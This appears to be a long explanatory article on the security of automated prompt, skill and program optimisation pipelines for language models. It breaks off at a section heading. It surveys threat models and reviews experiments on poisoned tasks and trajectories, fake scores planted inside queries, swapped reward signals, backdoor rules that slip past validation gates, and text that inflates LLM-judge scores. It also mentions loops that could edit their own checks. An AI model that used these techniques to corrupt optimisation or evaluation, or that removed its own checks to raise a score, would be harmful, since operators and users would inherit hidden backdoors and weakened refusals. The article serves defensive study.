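# Security of automated prompt and search optimisation pipelines for large language models

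## What is an automated prompt or search optimisation pipeline?

A large language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it reads before it answers. A prompt can contain instructions, worked examples or a longer file of procedures. Most people write prompts by hand and adjust them until the answers look right. An automated optimisation pipeline uses software to adjust the prompt in a loop, without changing the weights. The software tries a prompt on sample tasks, scores the answers, writes a new version and keeps that version if it scores better.

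Optimising the text instead of the model's weights has practical advantages. Customers of a closed commercial model often cannot retrain it (Yang, Gong and colleagues, *SkillOpt*, 2026). Retraining also takes many trial runs. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared a prompt optimiser with a standard reinforcement learning method on six tasks, using the small open model Qwen3 8B. The prompt optimiser's results were 6% better on average, with up to 35 times fewer runs.

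### The loop and its notation

One round has five stages.

1. The pipeline runs the *target model* on a batch of tasks with the current *artefact* in front of it. The artefact is whatever the loop is improving: a system prompt, a set of examples, a program, or a *skill*, meaning a file of instructions that an agent reads before each job.
2. An *evaluator* scores each output. It can be a script that compares the output with a stored *reference answer*, a reward model (a model trained to give scores), a language model acting as judge, or a person.
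3. The pipeline gathers *feedback* for the next stage. This always includes scores and often includes a written critique. For an agent that calls tools over many steps, the pipeline may add the *trajectory*, the record of what the agent did.
4. The *optimiser*, usually a second language model, reads the feedback and writes one or more *candidates*.
5. The pipeline scores the candidate on separate tasks, and if it beats the *incumbent*, the version now in force, the pipeline stores it in the incumbent's place.

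Write $p_t$ for the artefact in round $t$, $x_i$ for a task, $y_i$ for the target model's output on it, $s_i$ for the score and $c_i$ for the critique. The optimiser $O$ then produces a candidate

$$p' = O\big(p_t,\ \{(x_i, y_i, s_i, c_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}\big).$$

The last stage is the *validation gate*. Let $S_V(p)$ be the average score of artefact $p$ on a validation set $V$. Then

$$p_{t+1} = \begin{cases} p' & \text{if } S_V(p') > S_V(p_t) \\ p_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

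The inequality is strict, so a tie leaves the incumbent in place. SkillOpt works this way, but designs vary, and some have no separate gate. A careful pipeline also reserves a third set of tasks, the *held-out test*, for use only after the search ends.

None of these formulas updates the model's weights. The optimiser's only information about how well the artefact performs comes from $x_i$, $y_i$, $s_i$ and $c_i$.

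### One round with a refund classifier

In an invented example, an online shop wants a model to sort customer messages into REFUND and OTHER. The starting prompt $p_0$ is a one-line instruction to reply with either label, and the shop has ten training messages with reference answers.

The target model labels seven of the ten messages correctly, a score of 0.7. It misses one from a customer who was charged twice and wants the money back but never uses the word "refund". It also wrongly labels as REFUND a question about when an already approved refund will arrive and a request for a different shoe size. The optimiser gets the prompt, the ten messages, the labels, the scores and a critique. The critique is roughly that the prompt leaves "refund" undefined, so the model is matching on the word and on general unhappiness when it should look for a request to return money. The optimiser writes a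 candidate $p_1'$ that adds two sentences. The first tells the model to choose REFUND whenever the customer asks for money back, in whatever words. The second tells it to label exchange requests and questions about already approved refunds as OTHER.

The gate then tests both prompts on twenty validation messages. The old prompt gets 14 right and the candidate gets 17, so $S_V$ rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and the pipeline adopts the candidate. From then on, the model follows those two sentences when it handles any message to the shop.

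A gate of only twenty messages will sometimes promote a candidate that did well by chance. Suppose the candidate fixed four of the messages and broke one. If each of those five changes were equally likely to be a fix or a break, a result at least that good would occur in 6 cases out of 32, or about 19% of the time. A loop that proposes dozens of candidates is more likely to promote at least one by chance.

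### Three families of optimiser

The first family rewrites the artefact from written feedback. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) uses criticism as a stand-in for the gradient used to train neural networks. One model call criticises the answer, a second uses the criticism to suggest changes to the prompt, and a third writes the new prompt. On an object-counting task, GPT-4o improved a prompt for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo over twelve rounds of three examples, with a validation check after each round, and accuracy on 100 test items rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. TextGrad stores only the current prompt, whereas GEPA keeps a pool of candidates with their ancestry and their score on each validation task. GEPA's optimiser receives the current prompt, the trajectory, the score and any text the evaluator produced, such as a compiler error. A new prompt enters the pool if it beats its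 parent on a small batch. It can then become a parent if no other candidate beats it on at least one validation task, even if its average score is mediocre. SkillOpt stores a skill file and limits how many additions, deletions and replacements the optimiser can make per step. Its optimiser is given batches of successful and failed trajectories and a list of recently rejected edits.

The second family relies on sampling and selection. OPRO, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, uses no written critique. At each step, its optimiser model receives the twenty best prompts so far with their scores, plus three example tasks, and writes eight new prompts. On grade-school maths problems, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the target model, the search found an instruction that scored 80.2%, against 71.8% for "Let's think step by step." OPRO scores prompts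 by their accuracy on part of the training data (3.5% of it in that experiment), with no separate acceptance test. DSPy, a framework for building systems out of several model calls, has optimisers that choose examples as well as instructions, a process that *DSPy* (2023) calls compiling. One of these optimisers is MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. It runs training inputs through the system and keeps the runs that score above a threshold as candidate examples. A proposer model writes instructions based on a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some successful runs. A statistical model then uses the scores to choose which combinations of instructions and examples to try next. MIPRO stores the winning instruction and examples for each model call, so pieces of training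 data can appear word for word in the production prompt.

The third family evolves programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a population of programs, has a language model mutate some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user typically supplies. In *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a description of the problem, the parent program, and some earlier programs with their scores. It returns edits, and the resulting child program is added to the database with its score. *OpenEvolve* (Sharma, 2025) describes an open-source version that started from a crude method of packing 26 circles into a square and raised the sum of the radii from about 1.87 to 2.634. A packing program does not steer a language model once it is in use, but it does during the search,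 because the pipeline pastes stored programs into the prompts of later rounds. Wang and colleagues list an "unhackable" evaluator among the things a user must prepare by hand. They treat the OpenEvolve and AlphaEvolve versions of circle packing as different problems because OpenEvolve's checker accepts errors of up to one millionth and AlphaEvolve's does not.

The families overlap, and new optimisers appear quickly. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) lists more than a dozen prompt and skill optimisers, including several that also try to cut running costs, and notes that all the skill optimisers it surveys learn from task outcomes. The same optimisers can be used to attack models, and Agrawal and colleagues demonstrate adversarial prompt search with GEPA.

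### How widely organisations use them

The best survey evidence suggests that only a minority of agent developers used automated prompt optimisation, at least in late 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and kept the 86 responses that described systems in production or pilot use. Of the 53 who answered the question on prompts, about five (9%) used a prompt optimiser, while 79% wrote prompts by hand, with or without help from a model. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, one of which had tried automated optimisation. They recruited partly through events at Berkeley, where much of the work on GEPA took place, so any bias in the sample is probably towards people who know these tools.

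Those answers date from July to October 2025, and the later evidence comes mostly from people with an interest in promoting these tools. DSPy's website lists 32 users, including Shopify, AWS and Moody's. Some entries describe a chatbot or a scheduling assistant without mentioning optimisation, and a company can build with DSPy without running its optimisers. The GEPA project advertises more than 50 production uses.

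*How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes how Dropbox tuned the model that decides which documents are relevant to a search. Dropbox uses such judges for ranking, generating training data and offline evaluation, so a fault in one optimised judge could affect all three. Three months later, *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) described how the company improved its chat agent using language model judges that read the agent's full trajectories.

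Program search is also used in production. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system a core component of Google's infrastructure and credits it with a circuit design now in the company's next generation of AI chips. Google Cloud opened the service to all customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes the payments company Klarna, whose run went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. No engineer reads that many programs closely, so the evaluator does nearly all the reviewing in a run of that size. At JetBrains, another customer, engineers are still responsible for the benchmark and the release decision.

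So use has very likely grown since the survey, and some of it is now in large companies. Nobody seems to have measured how much it has grown.

### Why fixed weights do not make the loop safe

A pipeline that cannot modify a model can still do it a lot of harm, because small changes to the text it is given can have large effects. In the OPRO experiments, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but an instruction that blended the two scored 49.4% on the same model and the same test. SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's score on a spreadsheet benchmark from 41.8% to 80.7% by adding a text file, and its finished files are only 300 to 2,000 tokens long. If a short text can change behaviour this much in the intended direction, there is no reason to expect it to have less effect in another.

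The stored text also lasts. Wahi argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) that an instruction accepted into a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers, unlike a bad answer in a single conversation. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), for example, describes how SkillOpt places the complete current skill file in front of every later task, without selecting the relevant parts.

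The gate detects only errors that the validation messages test for. In the refund classifier example, suppose somebody had tampered with the critique so that the optimiser added a third sentence assigning every complaint about gift cards to OTHER. If no validation message mentions a gift card, the candidate still scores 17 out of 20 because of its other sentences, and the gate accepts it. The next round then starts from the corrupted prompt, and nothing in particular would lead the optimiser to remove a sentence that has never lowered the score.

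Some of the text that shapes later rounds never reaches the deployed file. SkillOpt's optimiser keeps private notes on which kinds of edit have worked and reads them before proposing more. A reviewer who checks only the finished skill will not see those notes.

One advantage of text over weights is that people can read it, compare versions and go back to an old one. Wahi acknowledges this but adds that a readable instruction can still have effects that are hard to foresee. Rolling back also requires someone to notice a problem.

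Poisoning an optimisation loop differs from training-time poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns its weights and the damage sits in numbers that are hard to read. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) assumes a much weaker attacker, who has no access to the weights, the training process or the optimiser's code but can influence some of the tasks that enter the loop and, in some cases, the feedback. Replacing a poisoned model removes its weights, but a poisoned skill stays in its folder and would probably affect the new model from the first task. Yang and colleagues found that good skills often still help after such a change. A spreadsheet skill trained in OpenAI's Codex agent raised scores by 59.7 points in Anthropic's Claude Code, and a bad rule could plausibly transfer just as well.

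A one-off prompt injection is text in data, such as an email or web page, that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. It can do serious harm in the session where the model reads it, but it doesn't affect later sessions unless something saves the result. An optimisation loop saves results, so an injection can affect later sessions. Zhao and colleagues note that vendors may run optimisation in batches over customer traffic, in which case a message to the refund desk is also a training item. The message can get an ordinary reply when it arrives, then change the prompt for every other customer when the optimiser processes the batch.

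## Who could attack such a pipeline, and through which inputs?

A customer is one possible attacker, because a message to the refund desk can end up as training material. Other attackers can reach different parts of the system. A threat model specifies who the attacker is, which inputs they can change, and which parts of the system they cannot reach.

Most published threat models for these loops, including that of Zhao and colleagues, assume weak attackers. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the attacker contributes tasks and their reference answers but cannot touch the model, the optimiser, the scoring code or the skill file. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a user who adds records to a shared pool of trajectories and can read the published skills but not the rest of the pool. In *CPInj* (Liao,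 Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2026), the attackers are some of the participants in a scheme where each participant tunes a prompt on their own data and a central server merges the results.

Contributing answers, sessions or prompts does not require breaking into a computer. The attacker supplies material that the pipeline would read anyway.

### Nine entry points

The last column of the table is mostly reasoning from the loop's design, because few experiments follow an artefact for long after an attack.

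| Entry point | Realistic attacker | Access needed | Need not control | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task inputs | Any customer, if the operator optimises on live traffic | An ordinary account | Reference answers, scores, optimiser | The rounds that use the input, plus the life of any rule drawn from it |
| Training reference answers | A contributor to a shared benchmark or scraped question set; a labelling contractor | Permission to submit tasks with answers | Validation set, scoring code | Every round that reuses the item, plus the life of any resulting rule |
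| Validation reference answers | The same contributor, if one dataset supplies both sets; otherwise an insider | Permission to submit or edit validation items | Training data, the text of the candidates | Every gate decision until someone corrects the answers and rescores the incumbent |
| Numeric scores | An employee of, or intruder at, an outside scoring service; a paid rater | The service, its credentials or a share of the ratings | Tasks, answers, the optimiser's instructions | As long as the access lasts; candidates that won in that time stay |
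| Written critiques | Anyone whose text the judge model reads | Text in a task or a tool's output | The judge's instructions, the numeric scores | One round, or longer if the optimiser keeps notes |
| Trajectories | A user of a shared pool, perhaps with several fake accounts | Ordinary use of the agent | Other users' records, the filters, the skill file | Until someone removes the derived skill |
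| Prompts contributed by others | A participant in shared prompt optimisation | Membership and access to a language model | The server, other participants' data | Several rounds, because the merged prompt goes back to everyone |
| Evaluation environment | The owner of a website or tool that the agent uses during tests | One page, tool or file | The dataset, the prompts, the scoring code | As long as tests use the altered item, plus the life of any resulting rule |
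| Software | A hijacked package maintainer; the author of a community tool | One release that the operator installs | Any of the data | Until the operator replaces it; everything the loop produced in the meantime is suspect |

*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attacks through poisoned trajectories still work after the trajectories are deleted. The researchers built a set of 150 trajectories: 65 poisoned, 65 comparison records with openly malicious wording, and 20 clean. A system called SkillX turned the trajectories into skills, and the researchers then deleted the poisoned records. On matched tasks, 80% of the attacks that had worked through a skill still worked. All model calls used DeepSeek-v4-flash. An attack counted as working when the system picked a skill that the researchers' detectors flagged, so nothing harmful had to run. Still, the result means that deleting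 the bad data, the obvious first step after an incident, can leave most of the attacks working.

Similarly, correcting a validation answer does not update the incumbent's score if the pipeline has already stored it. The pipeline will keep comparing new candidates with a score based on the wrong answer.

### Which of these attackers are realistic?

Submitting a query is the easiest form of access in the table, but it helps an attacker only if the operator feeds customer traffic into the optimiser. Few of the developers in Pan and colleagues' survey used a prompt optimiser at all, so the number feeding live traffic into one in late 2025 was probably small. In those cases, privacy rules can help the attacker. Zhao and colleagues note that a vendor may not be allowed to read individual customer requests and may see only the overall results of a run.

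A customer with an ordinary account can also affect more of the loop than the first row suggests. Zhao and colleagues' fake-reward attack puts text that looks like a score inside the query, so the attacker needs no access to the real scorer. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker who only submits queries, which cause the trusted agent to produce the poisoned trajectories itself.

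Altering the real scores is much harder. Only the scoring company's staff, someone with stolen credentials, the operator's engineers or, for human ratings, the raters could do it. Zhao and colleagues call the scenario realistic when an outside company hosts the reward model or when people do the labelling. That is plausible, but their experiment replaced every score in the run, whereas a hired rater would control only a fraction. Anyone who could rewrite every score would have deep access to the service or the operator's systems, and might well have more direct ways to do harm.

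A private validation set is hard to reach without inside help, and Koh and colleagues treat poisoned validation answers as a separate, stronger condition. The distinction matters because training answers determine which outputs count as failures, and so which rules the optimiser writes, while validation answers determine which candidate is selected.

In practice, though, an attacker may get both kinds of access at once. Suppose one contractor labelled 10% of the refund shop's messages, and the shop draws its twenty validation messages at random from the same large pool. The chance that at least one of the contractor's messages lands in the validation set is

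$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88,$$

and the expected number is two. The candidate in the refund example won by only three messages, so two is a lot. With a validation set of 100, the size Koh and colleagues used for their question-answering task, some of the contractor's items would almost certainly get in. The stronger condition is therefore realistic for any operator who splits a single contributed dataset at random. It is much less realistic for one who writes the validation tasks in-house.

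Attacks through a shared pool require a product in which strangers' sessions feed a common skill. A company that learns only from its own employees' sessions has far fewer potential attackers. Where strangers can contribute, the attack appears to take little effort. In one controlled test by Chen and colleagues, three consistent records in a batch of 30 were enough, though a single record was much weaker. The malicious participant described by Liao and colleagues needs only the initial prompt, access to a model and one sample question with its answer. However, shared prompt optimisation among parties who do not trust each other is probably still rare in production.

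The evidence of real attackers is strongest for contributed software. *EVOMAL* (2026) cites detection studies that found malicious skills already in circulation and notes that compromising one community tool exposes every agent that adopts it.

### What an attacker might want

Attackers' aims differ most in how they fare at the validation gate.

A saboteur aims to **lower accuracy**. The gate works against this by rejecting candidates that do worse on clean validation tasks, so the attack makes more sense where there is no gate. In Liao and colleagues' setting, the server can filter out suspicious prompts before it merges the rest, but its defences do not include scoring the merged prompt on trusted tasks.

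**Weaker refusals** would help an attacker who wants a public chatbot to answer requests it should decline. If the gate measures only helpfulness, a prompt that makes the model refuse less often may even score higher.

**A backdoor** changes behaviour only when a trigger is present. If no validation task contains the trigger, the backdoor passes the gate, as the gift-card rule did.

**Data theft** requires an artefact that makes the agent pass on secrets while still completing its task normally. How much the attacker can take depends on what the agent can see and do. The refund classifier would leak very little because it can only answer with one of two labels. An agent with access to email or the web could send out whole documents.

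Wasted computation raises the bill. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a skill that improves all its other skills. Each new skill can set off another review, which can create more skills. A gate that checks only accuracy would miss the computation wasted in this loop.

A 50% success rate at weakening refusals and a 50% rate at planting a backdoor are not equally serious, because "success" means something different for each aim.

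### Why accidents have the same effect

The optimiser receives no information about why a value is wrong. Suppose the shop's reference answer for the customer who wanted a different shoe size is REFUND. An employee may have chosen that label by accident, or a saboteur may have chosen it deliberately. Either way, the model's correct answer, OTHER, scores zero, and the critique explains why it was a mistake. The optimiser therefore receives the same evidence for writing a rule that treats exchanges as refunds.

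Accidental errors tend to fall on unrelated messages and pull the prompt in different directions, whereas an attacker can make every error pull it the same way. But if an employee misreads the labelling guidelines, or a script drops the last line of every answer, the errors will also be consistent, and the loop can learn from them just as readily. Intent matters more after the errors are fixed, because an attacker may try again by another route.

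An operator can also cause harm unintentionally through the choice of metric. Zhao and colleagues ran TextGrad for 50 steps on harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 as both target model and optimiser, and tested the prompts on 300 other harmful requests. Nobody had tampered with the scores that guided the search. With a reward model's helpfulness score, the attack success rate never rose above its starting level. It rose by up to 0.18 with the same model's correctness score, and by up to 0.16 with a different reward model. These figures are peaks over the 50 steps, so they overstate the increase at a typical step. The training requests were also all harmful, so the runs combine bad inputs with an operator's honest mistake.

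Lin and colleagues catalogue 58 threats, 12 of which need no outside adversary. In one of these, an agent gradually loses safety-related memories as it stores more notes about how to finish tasks.

### A grid of 25 cells and two case studies

Lin and colleagues' analysis, based on software versions from June 2026, covers a wider class of systems than prompt optimisers. Their "self-evolving agents" can change their weights, memory, tools or internal design without a person approving each step. The researchers divide such an agent into five modules:

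- Brain, the model's weights
- Cognitive Resource, which includes prompts, examples and memory
- Execution, the tools and skills
- Self-Design, the agent's own workflow and its rules for changing itself
- Collective, a population of agents that share what they learn

They cross these with five stages of the agent's life: Bootstrap (initial set-up), Propose, Evaluate, Commit (storing the change) and Serve. They rate 17 of the resulting 25 cells as critical, meaning no effective defence exists. They rate seven as high, meaning current defences are insufficient, and one as partly mitigated.

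These are the researchers' judgements, and the 17 does not come from an experiment. The number also does not apply to a prompt optimiser, because the Brain row is largely irrelevant when the weights are fixed and the Collective row applies only when agents share what they learn. Self-Design, which the researchers rate as the worst row, matters if the loop can edit its own checks, since removing a check might raise the score. The grid is more useful as a checklist than as an estimate of risk.

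Lin and colleagues sort attackers into five levels of access: the user interface, outside data, the evaluation signal, the supply chain and fellow agents. Making a lasting change to an ordinary system usually requires access to the supply chain. In a system that learns from its users, someone with an ordinary account may be able to make a lasting change, because the learning loop saves it.

The case studies measured how two open-source personal assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, handled 40 attack scenarios, ten each against integrity, confidentiality, availability and privacy. Both assistants used GPT-5 as the underlying model, and each scenario ran three times. Hermes can gain skills in two ways. In its background review, a second agent reads recent interactions and writes skills from them without a security scan. All 40 payloads became stored skills this way in every run. Hermes can also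 install skills from a public hub, where a scanner does run. The scanner blocked one of the 40 payloads and partly detected three more. OpenClaw queued all 40 for the user's approval.

The paper's abstract and conclusion misreport some of these results. The abstract attributes the scanner's 2.5% block rate to the background route, where no scanner ran, and the conclusion reports that the scanner blocks five of eight payloads. The scenario-by-scenario results support 40 of 40 and 1 of 40.

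"Persisted" means that Hermes saved a skill, not that a theft or outage occurred. Some of the scenarios start from messages that an innocent user might send. In one, a user confides that work is stressful, and Hermes writes a skill that tracks signs of the user's emotional state. The experimental set-up lists no harmless conversations for comparison, so 40 of 40 may largely show that Hermes saves what it is given. OpenClaw's perfect result is also limited, because the study did not test whether real users would have rejected the 40 proposals.

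The difference between the two products may also be smaller than it looks, because much of the measured gap may come from a default setting. Nous Research, which develops Hermes, states in its *Skills System* documentation that the agent writes skills freely by default, including during background review. An operator can change one line of configuration to hold every skill change until a person approves it.

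## What happens when the score or feedback is falsified?

An optimiser uses the scores it receives to write its next prompt, so anyone who controls the scores has some control over the prompt. An attacker with access to the scoring system can replace a score at its source. Without that access, an attacker can still write a fake score into a task where the optimiser will read it, or get text into an answer that leads a language model judge to give a higher mark.

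In the main experiment on replaced and fake scores, Zhao and colleagues tested whether such scores could push a chatbot's system prompt towards making the chatbot answer harmful requests.

### The experiment

The researchers randomly split HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, into 100 training and 300 test items. The starting system prompt was one sentence telling the model to be a helpful assistant.

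The rest of the set-up matched the earlier comparison of metrics, with GPT-4.1 in both roles and 50 steps of TextGrad. At each step a reward model scored the answers to ten training requests. The reward model gives separate marks for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the default runs used only helpfulness. To measure harm, the researchers ran the prompts on the 300 test requests, and a classifier made for HarmBench, combined with some fixed rules, decided which answers were harmful. The share of harmful answers is the attack success rate, or ASR. The reported result is

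$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max(\text{ASR}_1, \dots, \text{ASR}_{50}) - \text{ASR}_0,$$

where $\text{ASR}_0$ is the rate under the starting prompt. The researchers chose the maximum because an operator might stop the search at any step, and they wanted a cautious figure.

| Training requests | Score given to the optimiser | Starting ASR | Highest ASR | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
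| Harmful | A different reward model's score | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Harmful | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Harmful | Harmfulness, in place of helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Harmful, using the Trace optimiser | Harmfulness, in place of helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Harmful, with fake scores in the text | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Harmful, with fake scores in the text | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
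| 10% harmful with fake scores, 90% mostly harmless | Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Harmful, with fake scores and marked boundaries | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Rounding explains why some increases differ by 0.01 from the subtraction.

### Why one helpfulness score gave some protection

In the run with harmful requests and helpfulness scores, all 50 prompts were safer than the original. Zhao and colleagues report that after the first batch, the optimiser rewrote the prompt to put safety first, although it had been instructed only to raise helpfulness.

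They suspected that the reward model's helpfulness score also reflected harmlessness. If so, a polite refusal of a harmful request would score better than a harmful answer, and the optimiser would learn to write prompts that produce refusals. To check, they kept the requests and both models the same and changed only the score. The protection disappeared with both alternative scores, which they describe as isolating helpfulness more strictly. GPT-4.1's own safety training was identical in all three runs, so it cannot explain the difference.

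Replacing a vague helpfulness score with a stricter measure of correctness is a sensible engineering change, but nothing in the pipeline would warn the operator that the old score had also been rewarding refusals. The effect should be smaller in a pipeline that handles few harmful requests, though Zhao and colleagues did not test that case. Tuning a prompt on refund messages, for example, provides little evidence for or against refusing.

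### Replacing the real score

In the strongest attack, the researchers replaced every helpfulness score with a harmfulness score, while the optimiser's instructions were still to increase helpfulness. At the worst step, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 0.54, or about 162 harmful answers in 300, up from about 21. The most harmful prompt told the model to disregard its internal safety rules. Trace, an optimiser that works quite differently from TextGrad, produced a similar peak, so the weakness is not specific to TextGrad.

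The optimiser received scored answers and wrote prompts to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. Nothing in its input showed that the scores measured the wrong thing. A written critique that praised harmful answers would look odd to a person reading the log, but that person could not tell from the scores alone what they measured.

However, the headline figure makes this attack look more reliable than it was. The results also include the average of the optimised score over each run. In these two runs that score is harmfulness itself, so the average shows roughly how harmful a typical prompt was. It was 0.18 with TextGrad and 0.08 with Trace, against starting values of 0.07 and 0.08. If the averages cover all the steps, as they seem to, a typical TextGrad prompt drew a harmful answer a little under a fifth of the time, and a typical Trace prompt was no more harmful than the original,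 even though one reached 0.53. An attacker who controls every score can clearly produce a very harmful prompt at some point in the search. Whether the operator deploys that prompt depends on when the search stops and how the pipeline picks a winner, and the experiment tested neither.

The maximum also rises by chance. With 300 test requests and a true rate of 0.07, the standard error of one measurement is

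$$\sqrt{\frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{300}} \approx 0.015.$$

The highest of 50 independent measurements is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the true value, so an unchanged prompt would show an apparent increase of about 0.03. Real prompts also differ from each other, and if the true rate varied from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.05 around an unchanged average, the peak would be about 0.11 above that average. These figures are rough because the 50 measurements share the same test requests and each prompt is derived from the previous one. They are far too small to explain an increase of 0.48 or 0.23, but they could explain one of 0.07 or 0.10.

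Zhao and colleagues' second measure, the share of steps at which the ASR went up, doesn't help much in judging whether the prompts became more dangerous overall. The share was 49% in the run with harmful requests alone, where the prompts became safer, and 44% in the run with fake scores, where they became much more dangerous.

### A fake score inside the query

The fake-reward attack works because the optimiser reads a whole batch as one long text, in which each request is followed by an answer and a score. If a request ends with something that looks like a score, the optimiser can treat it as real feedback. In the refund example, a customer's message would include a fake score, which would appear a line or two away from the real one.

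The fake scores have to follow a pattern. In the experiment, requests likely to draw a harmful answer had high fake scores and low-risk requests had low ones, so harmful answers appeared to earn high scores. The genuine scores stayed in the batch throughout. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacker could estimate which requests are likely to draw harmful answers by sending them to the public chatbot beforehand and noting the replies.

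The fake scores raised the result from −0.02 to 0.23. This is the best-controlled comparison in the study, because the added text was the only difference between the two runs. At the peak, the model gave harmful answers to about 90 of the 300 test requests.

The genuine helpfulness scores averaged 0.57 in the attacked run, slightly below the 0.61 in the clean run. The researchers suggest that operators could treat such a decline as a warning sign, but it would be a weak one, because an operator under attack has no clean run on the same data for comparison, and 0.57 is still above the starting score of 0.55. The decline was even smaller when only 10% of requests were poisoned, with an average of 0.60.

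Combining fake scores with the correctness metric gave an increase of 0.48. Most of this is the sum of two separate effects. Changing the metric alone raised the result by 0.20 (from −0.02 to 0.18), and adding fake scores alone raised it by 0.25, which together predict 0.43. Zhao and colleagues call the combined result a strong compounding effect, but it comes from a single run, and the remaining 0.05 could easily be noise. Whether or not the effects compound, the operator's choice of an unprotected metric let an attacker with an ordinary account do as much damage as one inside the scoring service who controlled every real score.

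The 10% run matters most for real deployments but is the hardest to interpret. Nine tenths of its requests came from WildGuardMix, which the researchers describe as mostly benign, and the ASR increased by 0.10. Zhao and colleagues compare this with −0.02, but that baseline comes from a run in which every request was harmful. Those harmful requests led the optimiser to write safety into the prompt. A mostly harmless batch is less likely to have this effect, so the ASR might have risen even without an attack. There was no control run with the same mixture of requests and no fake scores, so the 0.10 could come from the attack, the change of data or the upward bias of the maximum.

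There is good evidence that fake scores can mislead an optimiser that receives only harmful requests, but little evidence that they can do so when an operator has ordinary traffic and a few malicious customers.

The set-up also has no validation gate. The preprint reports one result per condition, with no error bars or repeated runs, and all runs used GPT-4.1. Zhao and colleagues published the paper in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The published abstract gives the same main figures to two decimal places, so the central results probably still come from the original runs.

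### Marking where each query begins and ends

To defend against falsified scores, the researchers have the pipeline put markers at the beginning and end of every query before the optimiser reads a batch. Any text between the markers came from a user, even if it looks like a score.

With the markers, the increase fell from 0.23 to 0.07 and the highest ASR fell from 0.30 to 0.15, still three times the 0.05 of the clean run, which had no fake scores. The helpfulness score averaged 0.61, the same as in the clean run, and the markers added only a few tokens.

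Boundary markers show the optimiser where a piece of text came from, but not whether it is true. If an attacker has replaced the real score, the false number appears outside the markers, where the real score should be. The markers also don't protect against a metric that ignores safety, or a query that misleads in some way other than posing as feedback. The researchers tested them against only one fixed attack, which the attacker did not try to adapt to the markers.

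Zhao and colleagues suggest detecting replaced scores by running several independent metrics and flagging cases where they disagree widely, but they did not test this. It should work best when the metrics come from different suppliers, since an attacker could otherwise falsify them all with one stolen credential. It would also produce false alarms, because metrics also disagree when nobody has tampered with them. In their experiments, helpfulness and correctness scores from the same reward model led to opposite results.

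### Text that persuades a judge

Many pipelines use a language model as a judge to score outputs that a script can't, such as summaries and long conversations. The judge has to read the answer it is scoring, so text in that answer can influence the score. A false score produced this way comes from the genuine evaluator in the normal format, and markers around the user's query don't prevent it.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, trying 15 attacks and 8 defences on 13 judge models, including GPT-5, across eight kinds of task. A small model wrote deliberately poor answers, people checked that they were poor, and the attack then added text to them or rewrote them. Some attacks used fixed templates, while others searched for effective wording. The researchers ran each randomised test with three seeds.

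On machine translation with four judges, the best attack, which combined several fixed templates, succeeded 94.6% of the time when the judge scored one answer at a time. This counts even a small rise in score as a success, as long as it exceeds any real change in quality. When the judge had to choose between the doctored answer and a good reference answer, it failed to choose the reference 51.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

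Attacks can succeed often while raising scores only slightly. Across seven attacks on GPT-5, the average success rate was 82.8%, but the average rise in score was only about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, after correction for changes in quality. For the open model gpt-oss-120B, the success rate was 92.1% and the average rise was about 2.6 points. A one-point rise would matter little if the pipeline only rejected terrible answers, but it could matter a great deal at a validation gate, where a candidate needs only a slightly higher average than the incumbent.

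In the comparisons with a reference answer, attacks succeeded 74.0% of the time on code summaries and 69.6% on text summaries, against roughly 30% on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues think this is because a summary has no single right answer, so superficial changes are harder to tell from real quality. The summary tasks are also the ones for which operators most need a judge.

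Templates that needed no feedback from the judge mostly beat the attacks that searched for better wording. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites success rates of 89% to 99% for optimised attacks. Differences in access to the judge probably explain this apparent contradiction. An attack tuned on one judge can work very well on that judge, but Li and colleagues often had to tune an attack on one model and try it on another, with a fixed budget. An outsider who cannot query a pipeline's private judge would be in a similar position.

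#### A reference answer does not solve the problem

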